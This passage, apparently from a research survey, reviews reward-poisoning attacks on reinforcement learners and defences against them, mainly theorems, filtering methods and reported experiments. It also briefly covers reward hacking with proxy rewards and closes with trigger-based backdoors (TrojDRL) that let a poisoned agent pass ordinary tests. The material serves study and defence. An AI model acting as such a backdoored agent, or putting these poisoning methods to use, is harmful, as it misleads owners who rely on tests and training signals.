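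In the first environment, the attacker sends the agent to the rewarding state in a share ε of the cases where A should have led to the other state. A then appears to lead to the rewarding state with probability (1 + ε)/2, as it does in the second environment. The agent's data now have the same distribution in both environments, so it must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. The attacker may by chance need to corrupt more episodes than its budget allows, but this happens at most about half the time, which lowers the bound from 1/2 to the 1/4 in the theorem.

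With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. Ignoring the discount on the first move, action A is worth 49.5 in the first environment and 50.5 in the second, while B is worth 50 in both. The wrong choice loses 0.5 on a scale of 100. So when an attacker controls one episode in a hundred, no algorithm can be sure of finding the exact optimum in every environment, but this result does not rule out a good defence.

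The attacker in this proof changes where the agent goes, not the rewards. The argument also works for attacks on rewards if the task lasts a single step. Let A give a reward of 1 with the same probabilities as before, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who changes a 0 to a 1 in a fraction ε of the episodes again makes the two environments look the same, and the wrong choice reduces the expected reward by ε/2, where rewards range from 0 to 1.

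### Natural policy gradient under contamination

To see how close existing algorithms come to this limit, Zhang and colleagues then studied natural policy gradient, which corrects the ordinary policy gradient for the way the policy's parameters affect its action probabilities. In their version, the learner plays a batch of episodes and takes from each a state, an action and an estimate of that action's Q-value. It fits a linear formula to these estimates by least squares, then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × fitted Q-value) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. False rewards enter through the regression, where each corrupted episode contributes one false data point.

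If every false reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in each false data point is bounded, so the corrupted episodes add error of order ε to the mean squared error of the fitted Q-values. The loss in the policy's return depends on the square root of that error, so it is of order √ε. The learner can achieve this without being given ε.

This scaling is worse than the lower bound's. If the attacker's share of the episodes falls by a factor of 100, the unavoidable loss falls by 100 but the guaranteed limit on the loss falls only by 10. The constants matter even more. For an environment with a finite number of states, the bound is roughly

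√(|A|κε / (1 − γ)⁵),

where |A| is the number of actions and κ measures how well the agent's starting points cover the states that the best policy visits, with 1 a very good value. With two actions, κ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 14,000 on a scale of 100, so the guarantee is empty. It begins to rule anything out only when the attacker controls fewer than one episode in two million. The theorem is evidence about how the damage grows with ε, and tells an owner little about how large it will be.

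The guarantee also assumes that Q-values are linear in known features and that the starting points already cover the important states. When the learner has to explore, Zhang and colleagues' best bound is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. At ε = 0.01, the factor ε^(1/7) is still about 0.5.

### Filtering out false episodes

Least squares breaks down when false rewards can be of any size, because one enormous value can pull the fit as far as the attacker likes. Filtered policy gradient, the paper's main algorithm, replaces the ordinary regression with one that discards suspicious data points. It uses an existing method called SEVER, which works as follows:

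1. Fit the formula to all the data points that remain.
2. For each point, compute the gradient of its squared error, which shows how strongly and in which direction the point pulls the fit. Subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its pull along that direction.
5. If the average score is below a set threshold, stop and keep the fit. Otherwise draw a random number between 0 and the highest score, discard every point that scores at least that much, and return to the first step.

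A small group of false points can shift the fit a long way only by pulling hard in the same direction, which makes the pulls in that direction vary widely. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the average score is above the threshold, the false points account for at least half of the total score. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so each round removes on average at least as many false points as honest ones. For example, if three points score 1 and a fourth scores 97, the filter always discards the fourth and has about a 1% chance of discarding each of the others.

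With the filter, the squared error is of order √ε regardless of how large the false rewards are. Taking the square root gives a loss of order ε^(1/4), so cutting the attacker's share by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of about 3. An owner who knows that honest rewards lie between 0 and 1 can clip rewards to that range and rely on the better √ε bound for natural policy gradient. The filter is more useful when honest rewards are noisy and occasionally large, because no fixed limit then separates them from false ones. Zhang and colleagues left open how much a better algorithm could narrow the gap between ε^(1/4) and the lower bound of order ε.

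The version for neural networks builds the filter into trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It scores single time steps instead of episodes. In each of four rounds it removes a fixed share of the data, ε/2 by default, so with ε = 0.01 and batches of 25,000 steps it discards 500 steps per update. The user therefore has to supply an estimate of ε, which the theoretical version does not need.

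The researchers tested the filtered version of TRPO on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The attacker controlled 1% of the episodes and multiplied every reward in them by −δ. For each learner, the researchers tried δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and kept the most damaging value, with three random seeds per experiment. Ordinary TRPO failed completely on all six robots, each time at δ = 64. The filtered version did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. On the humanoid, the hardest of the six, ordinary TRPO also learned well at δ = 1, 2 and 4, which fits the theorem about bounded corruption.

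In a further run with δ = 100, the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to run backwards under ordinary TRPO but forwards under the filtered version. If 99% of rewards are uncorrupted and 1% are multiplied by −δ, the average reward for a given movement is 0.99 − 0.01δ times its true value. At δ = 100 this multiplier is −0.01, so the learner earns slightly more on average by doing the opposite of what its owner wants, which probably explains the backwards running. At δ = 64 the multiplier is still 0.35, and the failures there presumably come from noise, because a few enormous rewards outweigh the uncorrupted ones in a batch.

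These results are encouraging, but the attack was crude. The attacker adjusted only δ and did not try to evade the filter, which caught a larger share of the false data as δ grew. A flipped reward multiplied by 64 is an easy outlier to find. A subtler attacker would spread smaller changes along directions in which uncorrupted data already vary. The theorem covers that attacker in principle, but only with the weak ε^(1/4) bound and only for linear Q-values.

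### Regret when the total corruption is limited

The contamination model concerns the quality of the final policy. For a system that earns or loses money while it learns, regret is the more natural measure, and the question becomes how fast regret grows with total corruption, C. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) gave the first answer that covers false transitions as well as false rewards. They define C as the number of corrupted episodes, which the learner does not know. The attacker chooses the false rewards and transitions before each episode, knowing how likely the learner is to pick each policy but not which one it will pick.

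The effect of corruption depends heavily on its timing. Many efficient learners are optimistic, meaning they choose the action with the highest value still plausible given their data. If an attacker uses the whole budget in the first episodes, such a learner can rate a good action as bad and hardly ever try it again.

Lykouris and colleagues protect against corrupted episodes by running several learners in layers. Layer ℓ receives the data from roughly one episode in 2^ℓ, chosen at random. If 100 episodes are corrupted, layer 7 sees about one episode in 128, so it receives fewer than one corrupted episode on average. Its estimates improve slowly but are reliable. Each layer passes down a list of the actions that could still be best, and the faster layer below may choose only from that list, so a slower layer can correct a faster one's errors. With C corrupted episodes, the reliable layer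 sees only about one episode in C, so it needs about C times as long to rule out a bad action.

This slowness explains why C multiplies the main term of their regret bound. Leaving out logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, the bound is

(1 + C)√T + C²,

where T is the length of training. If the learner can gain at most 1 in each round, its regret can't exceed T. Once C reaches √T, the first term alone is as large as T, and the bound no longer rules anything out. In a million rounds, this happens when the attacker corrupts a thousand of them, or 0.1%.

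Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds that add a corruption term to √T instead of multiplying the two. They measured corruption by its total size, Cʳ for rewards and Cᵖ for transitions, instead of by the number of corrupted episodes. If the attacker must act before seeing the learner's chosen policy, the bound is √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ), which becomes √T + Cʳ when the attacker changes only rewards. If the attacker acts after seeing each action, the bound is √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)². Their method treats every policy as a separate option to test, so it is too slow for all but small problems.

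False rewards are easier to withstand than false transitions. When the attacker leaves the transitions unchanged, some algorithms earn almost as much as the best fixed policy on the rewards they observe, with a shortfall of about √T, even if the reward function changes in every episode. If the false rewards change no policy's total reward by more than C, the best policy's observed total is at most C below its true total, and the learner's observed total is at most C above its true total. The learner's true shortfall is therefore at most about √T + 2C. The learner doesn't need to detect or filter false rewards, but the attacker has to choose each episode's false rewards before the learner acts.

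*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a method with a regret bound of order √T + C for false rewards and false transitions together. The method doesn't need to know the amount of corruption, C, in advance. It builds on algorithms that work well when given a suitable estimate of C. A higher estimate makes an algorithm harder to mislead but slower to learn. The method runs several of these algorithms with different estimates, picks one at random in each round, and is designed to do nearly as well as the one whose estimate suits the actual attack.

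The table gives the three bounds for a million rounds, omitting constants and using √T + C² as the middle bound. The comparison is rough because the definitions of C differ slightly.

| Corruption C | (1 + C)√T + C² | √T + C² | √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 11,000 |

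The term C in the last column cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because it matches an earlier lower bound that Wei and colleagues cite. In a simple case, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the learner does not know which is which. The attacker makes both give 0 for the first C rounds. The learner learns nothing from those rounds, so its expected loss is at least C/2 in at least one of the two arrangements.

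If the attacker corrupts a fixed share ε of all rounds, C is about εT, and the average regret per round approaches order ε. This matches the order of the lower bound in the contamination model and is much better than √ε. The question that Zhang and colleagues left open remains open, because the attacker here cannot react to the learner's current action. The guarantee also weakens outside environments with few states. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the efficient algorithm from Wei and colleagues has regret of order √((1 + C)T), or about 32,000 for C = 1,000 in a million rounds. They reach √T + C only with an algorithm too slow for practical use.

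In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) proved a bound of the same form for learners that build an explicit model of the environment, along with a matching lower bound for the corruption term. Their learner gives less weight to observations it is uncertain about, because a false value would distort those most. However, they assume that the learner knows the true rewards and that the attacker can corrupt only transitions, so their theorem does not cover reward poisoning.

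### Using the attacker's thrift

All these defences limit how much the attacker can do. Banihashem and colleagues set no such limit and rely instead on the attacker's wish to save effort. They assume the minimum-cost attack from the previous section, in which the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead of every other by a margin ε. (Here ε no longer means a share of episodes.) The agent receives only the falsified rewards, but from them it can work out the target policy, which is the best policy under those rewards, and something about what the attacker did.

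A thrifty attacker stops pushing a rival policy down as soon as it trails the target by exactly ε. If one of the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state, trails by more than that, the attacker had no need to push it down. Only the neighbours that trail by exactly ε are under suspicion. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a reward function R could be the true one if and only if

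R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) [ψ(neighbour) − ψ(target)]

for some numbers α(s, a) ≥ 0. Here R̂ is the falsified reward function, the sum runs over the suspicious neighbours, and ψ lists the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends on each action in each state. The agent then chooses the policy whose score is highest in the worst case over all these candidates.

The two-action example from the previous section shows how this works. The true rewards were 1 and 0.6, and the attacker changed them to 0.75 and 0.85 to give the second action a margin of 0.1. A defender who knows the margin sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and concludes that the true rewards could be 0.75 + α and 0.85 − α for any α of at least 0. Always taking the second action is risky, since α might be huge. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected reward is

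0.85 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1).

This can be arbitrarily low for p below 1/2. For p of at least 1/2, the worst case is α = 0, and the best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees 0.8. This policy also earns 0.8 on the true rewards, compared with 0.6 for the attacker's target and 1 for the best policy. The defence therefore recovers half of the loss without identifying the better action.

In larger environments the same calculation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The agent maximizes its score on the falsified rewards under the constraint that its score must not fall as any α rises. The defence policy then scores at least as high on the true rewards as on the falsified ones, so the owner can calculate its score on the falsified rewards and use that as a guaranteed minimum for its score on the true ones.

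Banihashem and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states, where the agent moves left or right and each move succeeds 90% of the time. The target policy scores 0.11 on the falsified rewards and −0.42 on the true ones. On the true rewards, the defence policy scores 0.03 and the best policy scores 0.34, so the defence closes about 59% of the gap between the target policy and the best one. The caption of their figure swaps the target policy's two scores, which must be an error, because the target would then beat the defence on the true rewards.

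### When the defence does harm

The defender needs to know the attacker's margin or at least an upper limit on it. If there really was an attack, guessing too high does no harm, because the smallest gap between the target and its neighbours then reveals the margin. But if the guess is too low, no neighbour looks suspicious and the agent adopts the target policy, so the protection is lost entirely. An attacker who knows the defender's limit can therefore defeat the defence by using a larger margin. In the two-action example, if the defender allows for margins up to 0.2, the attacker can use 0.3, which raises the size of the change from about 0.35 to about 0.49.

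Guessing too large a margin lowers the defender's reward when nobody has attacked. If the true rewards were 0.75 and 0.85, a defender who allowed for margins up to 0.2 would choose each action half the time and earn 0.8 on average instead of the available 0.85. The defender can't tell from the rewards alone whether a gap of 0.1 is natural or caused by an attacker.

The defence can also do worse than no defence after a real attack, even with the right margin. As α rises for a suspicious neighbour, the true score of any policy π changes at the rate

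Γ(π) = ⟨ψ(neighbour) − ψ(target), ψ(π)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If Γ is smaller for the defence policy than for the target policy, for even one suspicious neighbour, then some possible true reward function makes the defence worse than the target by any amount one cares to name. The guaranteed minimum still holds in that case. The defence policy's score doesn't fall as α rises, but the target's score rises faster.

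In the two-action example this cannot happen, because Γ is 0 for the defence and −1 for the target. More generally, Banihashem and colleagues rule it out if changing one action in the target policy alters the share of time spent in any state by at most μ², where μ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. In an environment with ten states, μ is at most 0.1, so the condition limits the shift from a single changed action to 0.01 at most. Few tasks in which the agent has to travel meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the defence improved on the target policy in both larger environments they tested, with 9 and 18 states, whenever the defender's limit was at least as high as the attacker's margin.

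Adding random noise to the falsified rewards also caused difficulty, because the gaps were no longer exactly equal to the margin and the defender missed some of the suspicious neighbours. A looser test for equality helped, but it made the defender suspect some neighbours wrongly when there was no noise. A deep learner would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it has only estimates of the gaps. The method as it stands also requires a finite list of states.

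### Rewards that are wrong without an attacker

Planning for the worst case over a set of plausible rewards also makes sense when the owner's reward function is imperfect. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply this approach to reward hacking, with no outside attacker. The owner has a reference policy that behaves acceptably and a proxy reward, which stands in for a true reward that nobody can write down. Liu, Sun and Zheng assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but may differ in any way elsewhere.

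The agent looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function with that correlation. Liu and colleagues solve the inner problem exactly. With both rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a policy's improvement over the reference policy in true reward is at least

rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. Suppose r = 0.6 and P = 2. If χ² is 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the policy earns the same proxy reward by departing further, so that χ² is 13, the guarantee falls to 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, and the policy may be worse than the reference. A high proxy score therefore counts for less when the agent has to behave very differently to get it.

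The researchers compared the method with an earlier one, occupancy-regularized policy optimization, which also penalizes departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. The five test environments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, watering tomatoes in a grid world and training a language model. The new method had better worst-case returns in all five, which is unsurprising because it optimizes worst-case return. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic environments. The method had higher average returns and less variation over most of that range. Its main weakness is that it needs a value for the correlation r, which nobody knows when the true reward is hidden. The researchers chose r by trying several values, and settled on values from 0.3 for traffic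 to 0.9 for glucose.

The method does not carry over directly to reward poisoning. It assumes that the proxy is at least somewhat informative in the states the reference policy visits, but the rewards in those states are the ones an attacker can most easily reach. If an attacker flips the sign of an accurate reward, its correlation r with the true reward becomes −1, and an agent that assumes r is positive will optimize a signal that rewards the wrong behavior.

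## Experiments that change reward values during training

Flipping the sign of a reward is also the simplest attack to try. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) tried it in 50 randomly generated mazes of 20 by 20 cells. The agent earns 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for reaching a goal, depending on the goal, and 0 for every other move. The goals lie 20 to 25 steps from the start, and one move in ten goes in a direction the agent did not choose. The agent learns with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value available. It keeps its Q-values in a table, so this is not deep learning, and the researchers left Atari games to future work.

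The attacker has no information about the learner. Whenever the agent reaches a goal, the attacker flips the sign of the reward with probability p. In the main experiments, the attack starts at episode 1,000, when the agent has already learned a route to a goal.

At p = 0.3, every agent's performance collapsed within a few episodes. Agents that seldom moved at random then recovered part of the loss, but agents that used softmax, which picks actions with higher Q-values more often, did not. Above p = 0.4, every learned policy failed, and only agents that moved mostly at random still reached a goal occasionally, by chance. At p = 0.3, the attacker needed more than 1,000 flipped rewards to ruin some of the agents. At p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough, and flipping the reward in every episode roughly halved that number.

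### Why the learner fails so early

If a goal gives a reward of r, the average reward under attack is

(1 − p)r + p(−r) = (1 − 2p)r.

At p = 0.3, a reward of r becomes 0.4r on average. All other rewards are 0 and stay 0, so the attack multiplies every reward by 0.4 on average, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The average changes sign only at p = 0.5, so a learner that averaged its rewards over a long period should still head for the goal at p = 0.3 or 0.4.

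SARSA with a fixed learning rate averages over only a short period. Majadas and colleagues set the rate to 0.125, so each update moves an entry one eighth of the way towards the latest target. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and the entry for the final step is 0.4, its average under attack at p = 0.3. One flipped reward lowers the entry to 0.225, a second to 0.07 and a third to −0.06. Three flips in a row first occur after about 50 visits to the goal on average. At p = 0.4, the entry averages 0.2 and two flips in a row make it negative, which takes about nine visits on average.

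A negative entry can do lasting damage because the agent then prefers moves with entries of 0 or more. It stops going to the goal, so it no longer collects the unaltered rewards that would correct the entry. The agent corrects an entry that is too high by repeating the move, but it tends to avoid moves whose entries are too low, so those errors persist. This asymmetry probably explains the failures below p = 0.5. It also explains why a constant attack needs few flips. Six in a row take an entry from 1 to below 0, and after that the agent rarely reaches the goal, which leaves the attacker little to flip.

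A further experiment supports this explanation. The attacker was active from the start, while the agent began by moving entirely at random and explored less and less over 5,000 episodes. Below p = 0.3, the agent ended up almost as good as without an attack. At 0.3 and 0.4, its policy deteriorated late in training, once it had nearly stopped exploring, and from p = 0.5 its policy was poor throughout training. Random moves keep taking the agent to the goal regardless of the values in its table, so its estimates stay close to the true averages while it explores. However, among agents with a fixed exploration rate, those that explored most were the most fragile, which Majadas and colleagues attribute to their reaching the goal less often.

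### Attacks that plan against a deep learner

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) describes an early attack on a deep learner that also used sign flips. Each time a double DQN, a variant of DQN, draws a batch of transitions for training, the attacker flips the sign of the reward to which the training loss is most sensitive, provided that the flip increases the loss. If a reward is 1 and the target is 0.5 below the network's estimate, the flip puts the target 2.5 below it and raises the squared error from 0.25 to 6.25. According to a survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), an attacker who could alter 5% of the experiences in each training step slowed the agent down, but the agent still eventually learned the best actions. A large training loss does not necessarily produce a bad policy. If the attacker had flipped a random 5% of the rewards,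 the average reward would still have been 0.9 times its true value.

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, designed an attack that directly lowers the learner's return. The attacker does not know the environment's dynamics but sees each batch of experience before the learner does. It can falsify rewards in only a limited number of batches, and the root-mean-square change within each batch is capped. The white-box attacker can read the learner's parameters. The black-box attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses and trains its own copy on the same data, so it has more information than "black-box" usually implies.

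For each batch, the attacker does the following:

1. It computes the policy that the learner would reach with the honest rewards.
2. It searches for false rewards, within the limit, that would give the learner's next policy the lowest estimated return. For this estimate it trains a critic of its own on honest rewards.
3. It compares the two resulting policies and attacks only if they differ more than in most earlier batches. With 20 attacks and 100 batches left, the difference must be in the top fifth.

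Sun and colleagues tested four policy-gradient learners, including PPO, on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and controlling three simulated robots. As a control, a random attacker changed rewards in the same number of batches by the same amount, but in arbitrary directions. This often had little effect, and in some cases the agent learned better than with unaltered rewards. Planned rewards did more damage even when the batches were chosen at random, and choosing the batches by the third step increased the damage in almost every case. The black-box version was weaker but still worked. In a demonstration with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the random attack barely changed the robot's behaviour, while the planned attack stopped it from hopping forward.

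The method needs a lot of computation, and the attacker has to hold back a whole batch before the learner uses it. That is impossible if the learner updates after every step, because the attacker can't change rewards that the learner has already used.

### Attacks that use only the current step

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attacker decides whether to change each reward as it arrives. Before training starts, it draws a random policy. In the action evasion attack, it subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the agent's action is close to the one the random policy would choose. In a maze with one correct turn at each junction, the random policy will probably pick the correct turn at one junction or more, and the agent then learns to avoid that turn and never gets out. The action inducing attack instead penalizes every action that is not close to the random policy's, so the agent learns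 to act like the random policy.

Both attacks save effort because the agent soon avoids the penalized actions, as it did with the lower-effort attack in the earlier two-action example.

For comparison, a third attacker changes rewards by the same fixed amount at random times. The table shows results for Hopper with SAC and TD3, two actor-critic methods that learn from a replay buffer. Training lasted 600,000 steps and each penalty was 25. Each figure is the return of the best policy reached at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, both methods scored about 3,500.

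| Steps the attacker may alter | SAC, random times | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing | TD3, random times | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

With a budget of 2% of steps, the evasion attack reduced the return of both SAC and TD3 by at least 98%. Randomly timed attacks had no effect on SAC's return and reduced TD3's by about 14%. The evasion attack's result is more impressive because a single good policy at any time during training would have raised the score.

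Changing rewards at random steps is a weak attack because it favours no action over another. Subtracting 25 from the reward on a random 1% of steps lowers the average reward of every action by 0.25, while a trained Hopper agent earns about 3.5 per step.

The results for deliberate attacks are less regular than they appear in the evasion columns. The inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%, and individual runs varied widely. At 1%, SAC had a mean of 2,224 and a spread of 1,118 (the paper labels the spread a variance, but it is probably a standard deviation). Both attacks failed against one DQN variant on the spacecraft landing task.

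Xu and colleagues also compared the evasion attack with Sun and colleagues' black-box attack on a PPO agent controlling Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Averaged over the whole of training, the agent's return per episode was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under the black-box attack and 14.8 under the evasion attack. It fell to −2.2 when the attacker penalized the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one. The evasion attack took 136 seconds of computing, against 7,050 for the black-box attack. However, this was a single task, and the attacker could make large changes to the rewards, with a root-mean-square of up to 1 in each batch, about 33 times the unattacked agent's average reward per step.

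Plain sign flipping was a weak attack when only 1% of steps could be altered. It reduced TD3's return on Hopper from 3,502 to 3,157 and left SAC's at 3,521. Xu and colleagues conclude that sign flipping is too weak to test a defence, and they criticize the experiments on filtered policy gradient for relying on it. This criticism is only partly fair, because those experiments also multiplied the flipped rewards by up to 64.

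An attack that alters few steps can still be easy to notice. Xu and colleagues made their penalties larger than the range of the average reward per step, because smaller ones might have had no effect. In MountainCar, one of their tasks, every unaltered reward is −1 and the penalty is 2.5, so a penalized step has a reward of −3.5. An owner could stop the attack completely by replacing any other value with −1. A penalty of 25 in Hopper would also be conspicuous.

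### Attacking when the learner is uncertain

In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attack a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent that controls a simulated wireless link. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. The attacker uses the gap between the estimates as a measure of the agent's uncertainty. When the gap is in the top quarter of the last 200 gaps, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability p. At p = 0.5, this changes the reward in about one step in eight.

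The attack reduced the data rate more than an attack that altered every second reward and one that altered rewards when the agent was exploring heavily. It also removed much of the benefit of a larger reflecting surface, which normally lets the agent transmit faster. Outperforming the fixed schedule is limited evidence of the attack's strength, because in a task that never ends, lowering every action's average reward equally leaves the best policy unchanged. The comparison with the exploration-based attack is more informative because that attack also responds to the learner.

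The attacker has to read both critics during training. Someone with that much access may well be able to edit the replay buffer or the network's parameters, which would cause harm more directly.

### Random noise and how to correct it

The random attacks above suggest that deep learners tolerate a good deal of noise, and other experiments support this when the noise averages zero. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) reports that PPO averaged 2,699 on Hopper with Gaussian noise added to every reward, compared with 2,123 with clean rewards. Chen and colleagues think mild noise helps the agent explore.

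Noise that shifts the average reward is more harmful than noise that doesn't. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and each has a 10% chance of being flipped. A true reward of r then becomes 0.1 + 0.8r on average. In a game that awards a point every 50 steps, the agent receives about 0.1 per step for staying alive and only 0.016 per step for scoring, so it may learn to survive without scoring.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, remove this bias by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate reward, a corrected value whose average equals the true reward. Let the two possible rewards be r₊ and r₋, let e₊ be the chance that a true r₊ appears as r₋, and let e₋ be the chance of the opposite error. The surrogate rewards are

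[(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) when the learner observes r₊, and

[(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) when it observes r₋.

In the example, an observed 1 becomes 1.125 and an observed 0 becomes −0.125. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 when the true reward is 0. If the rewards are 1 and −1 and both error rates are p, the formula divides the observed reward by 1 − 2p, which cancels the shrinkage in the maze experiment.

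The correction makes individual rewards more variable, so the learner needs more data. In the bound that Wang and colleagues prove for a form of Q-learning, the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². This factor is about 6 when both error rates are 30% and 100 when both are 45%. When both are 50%, the observed reward carries no information about the true one, and the formula divides by zero.

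When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting repeated observations of the reward for each state-action pair, treating the most common reward as the true one, and counting how often the others occur. This requires the true reward for each pair to be fixed, because otherwise real variation would be counted as error. On Atari games, where the exact same screen rarely appears twice, they treat neighbouring frames as the same state.

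Using estimated error rates, the correction raised PPO's combined score on five Atari games by just over 80%, both when the actual error rate was 10% and when it was 30%. At 30%, the score on Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, but the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. Unless the paper states otherwise, each result comes from only three trained policies per game, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

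Chen and colleagues replace the table of counts with a neural network that predicts the distribution of the observed reward from the state, the action and the next state. Their method divides the range of rewards into intervals and moves each observed reward to the interval with the highest predicted probability. If there are ten intervals and 70% of rewards are scattered at random over the wrong ones, the true interval still holds 30% of the observations and each wrong one only about 8%, so the most common interval is the right one. On four simulated robots, the method's return was the best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

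### Why correction fails against a deliberate attack

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward, not on the state or the action. This may be true of a faulty sensor, but not of a competent attacker. Suppose rewards are 1 or −1, and an attacker flips every reward for the correct turn at a few important junctions, or 1% of all rewards. An owner who knows the overall error rate and applies the formula divides every reward by 0.98. This changes the false −1 at a junction to −1.02, which is slightly further from the true reward of 1.

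Estimating the error rates does not help, because at the attacked junctions the learner observes only the false reward for the correct turn, so a majority vote selects it as the true reward. A network that predicts rewards from states and actions can also learn the attacker's pattern and reproduce it. The evasion attack creates such a pattern by penalizing certain actions every time the agent takes them, until the attack's budget runs out.

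An attacker can also change the pattern of errors during training. If the attack starts halfway through, error rates estimated from the first half are of little use, and an average over the whole run is wrong for both halves. Wang and colleagues accept that no method works against arbitrary corruption, in line with the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, and claim success only for errors with a fixed random pattern. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested their corrections against an attacker who chooses which rewards to falsify.

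### From simulators to real systems

In all these experiments, the attacker is a piece of code between a simulator and a learner. It can inspect and change every reward before the learner receives it, and nothing tries to detect it. The experiments show that standard deep learners do not reliably resist well-chosen false rewards without added defenses. They provide much less evidence about how easily someone could attack a working system.

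An attacker who alters 1% of rewards in the Hopper experiment still needs access to nearly all of them, since it must be ready whenever the agent takes a penalized action. The number of changes stays small because the agent learns to avoid those actions. A person who controls 1% of the accounts on a recommender system has much less influence, because they can falsify clicks only from those accounts, while the other 99% of users still respond honestly to the same recommendations. If the attacker can penalize an action only 1% of the times the agent takes it, a penalty of 25 lowers the action's average reward by 0.25.

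Full access is more plausible when an intruder has broken into the software that computes the rewards, or when one faulty component handles all of them. Such an intruder could be harder to detect than the simulated attackers, because the owner of a real system may have only the falsified rewards to go by, whereas the researchers could measure the true return and compare it with a clean run. Deep reinforcement learning also fails often enough without an attack that an owner might blame a poor result on the settings. Xu and colleagues found that, even with no attacker, the PPO algorithm learned Swimmer much less well in one implementation than in another.

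## Experiments that aim at a chosen behaviour

Most of the attackers in the previous section wanted only a low return, so researchers could judge them by how far the return fell. A targeted attacker wants the agent to learn a particular behaviour, and the return is a poor measure of that. A fully successful attack barely changes the return if the target policy earns nearly as much as the best policy, while a failed attack can lower the return considerably without teaching the agent any of the target behaviour.

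### How researchers score a targeted attack

The basic measure is how often the agent takes the chosen action. Rakhsha and colleagues use the average mismatch, the share of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target policy's. This figure should be compared with that of an unattacked agent, because the target policy and the agent's ordinary policy may agree in most states. If the mismatch is 10% with the attack and 15% without it, the attack has achieved very little. The mismatch also gives every step equal weight, so it can be small even when the attack has failed. For example, an attacker who cares about one road junction has failed if the agent departs from the target policy only there.

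The other measure is how much true return the agent keeps. It matters to an attacker who wants the owner to deploy the agent. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, study agents that misbehave only when a trigger, such as a small patch on the screen, is present. They set three conditions for a successful attack:

- Without the trigger, the agent earns about as much as a normally trained one.
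- With the trigger, it earns as little as possible.
- A normally trained agent earns about the same with the trigger as without it.

The last condition rules out triggers that would confuse any agent, such as a patch that hides the ball.

An agent that meets these conditions will pass ordinary tests. Suppose the trigger appears in one episode out of 1,000 and the agent earns nothing in that episode. Its average return falls by 0.1%, much less than the usual difference between two training runs. If the owner's tests never include the trigger, the return does not fall at all.

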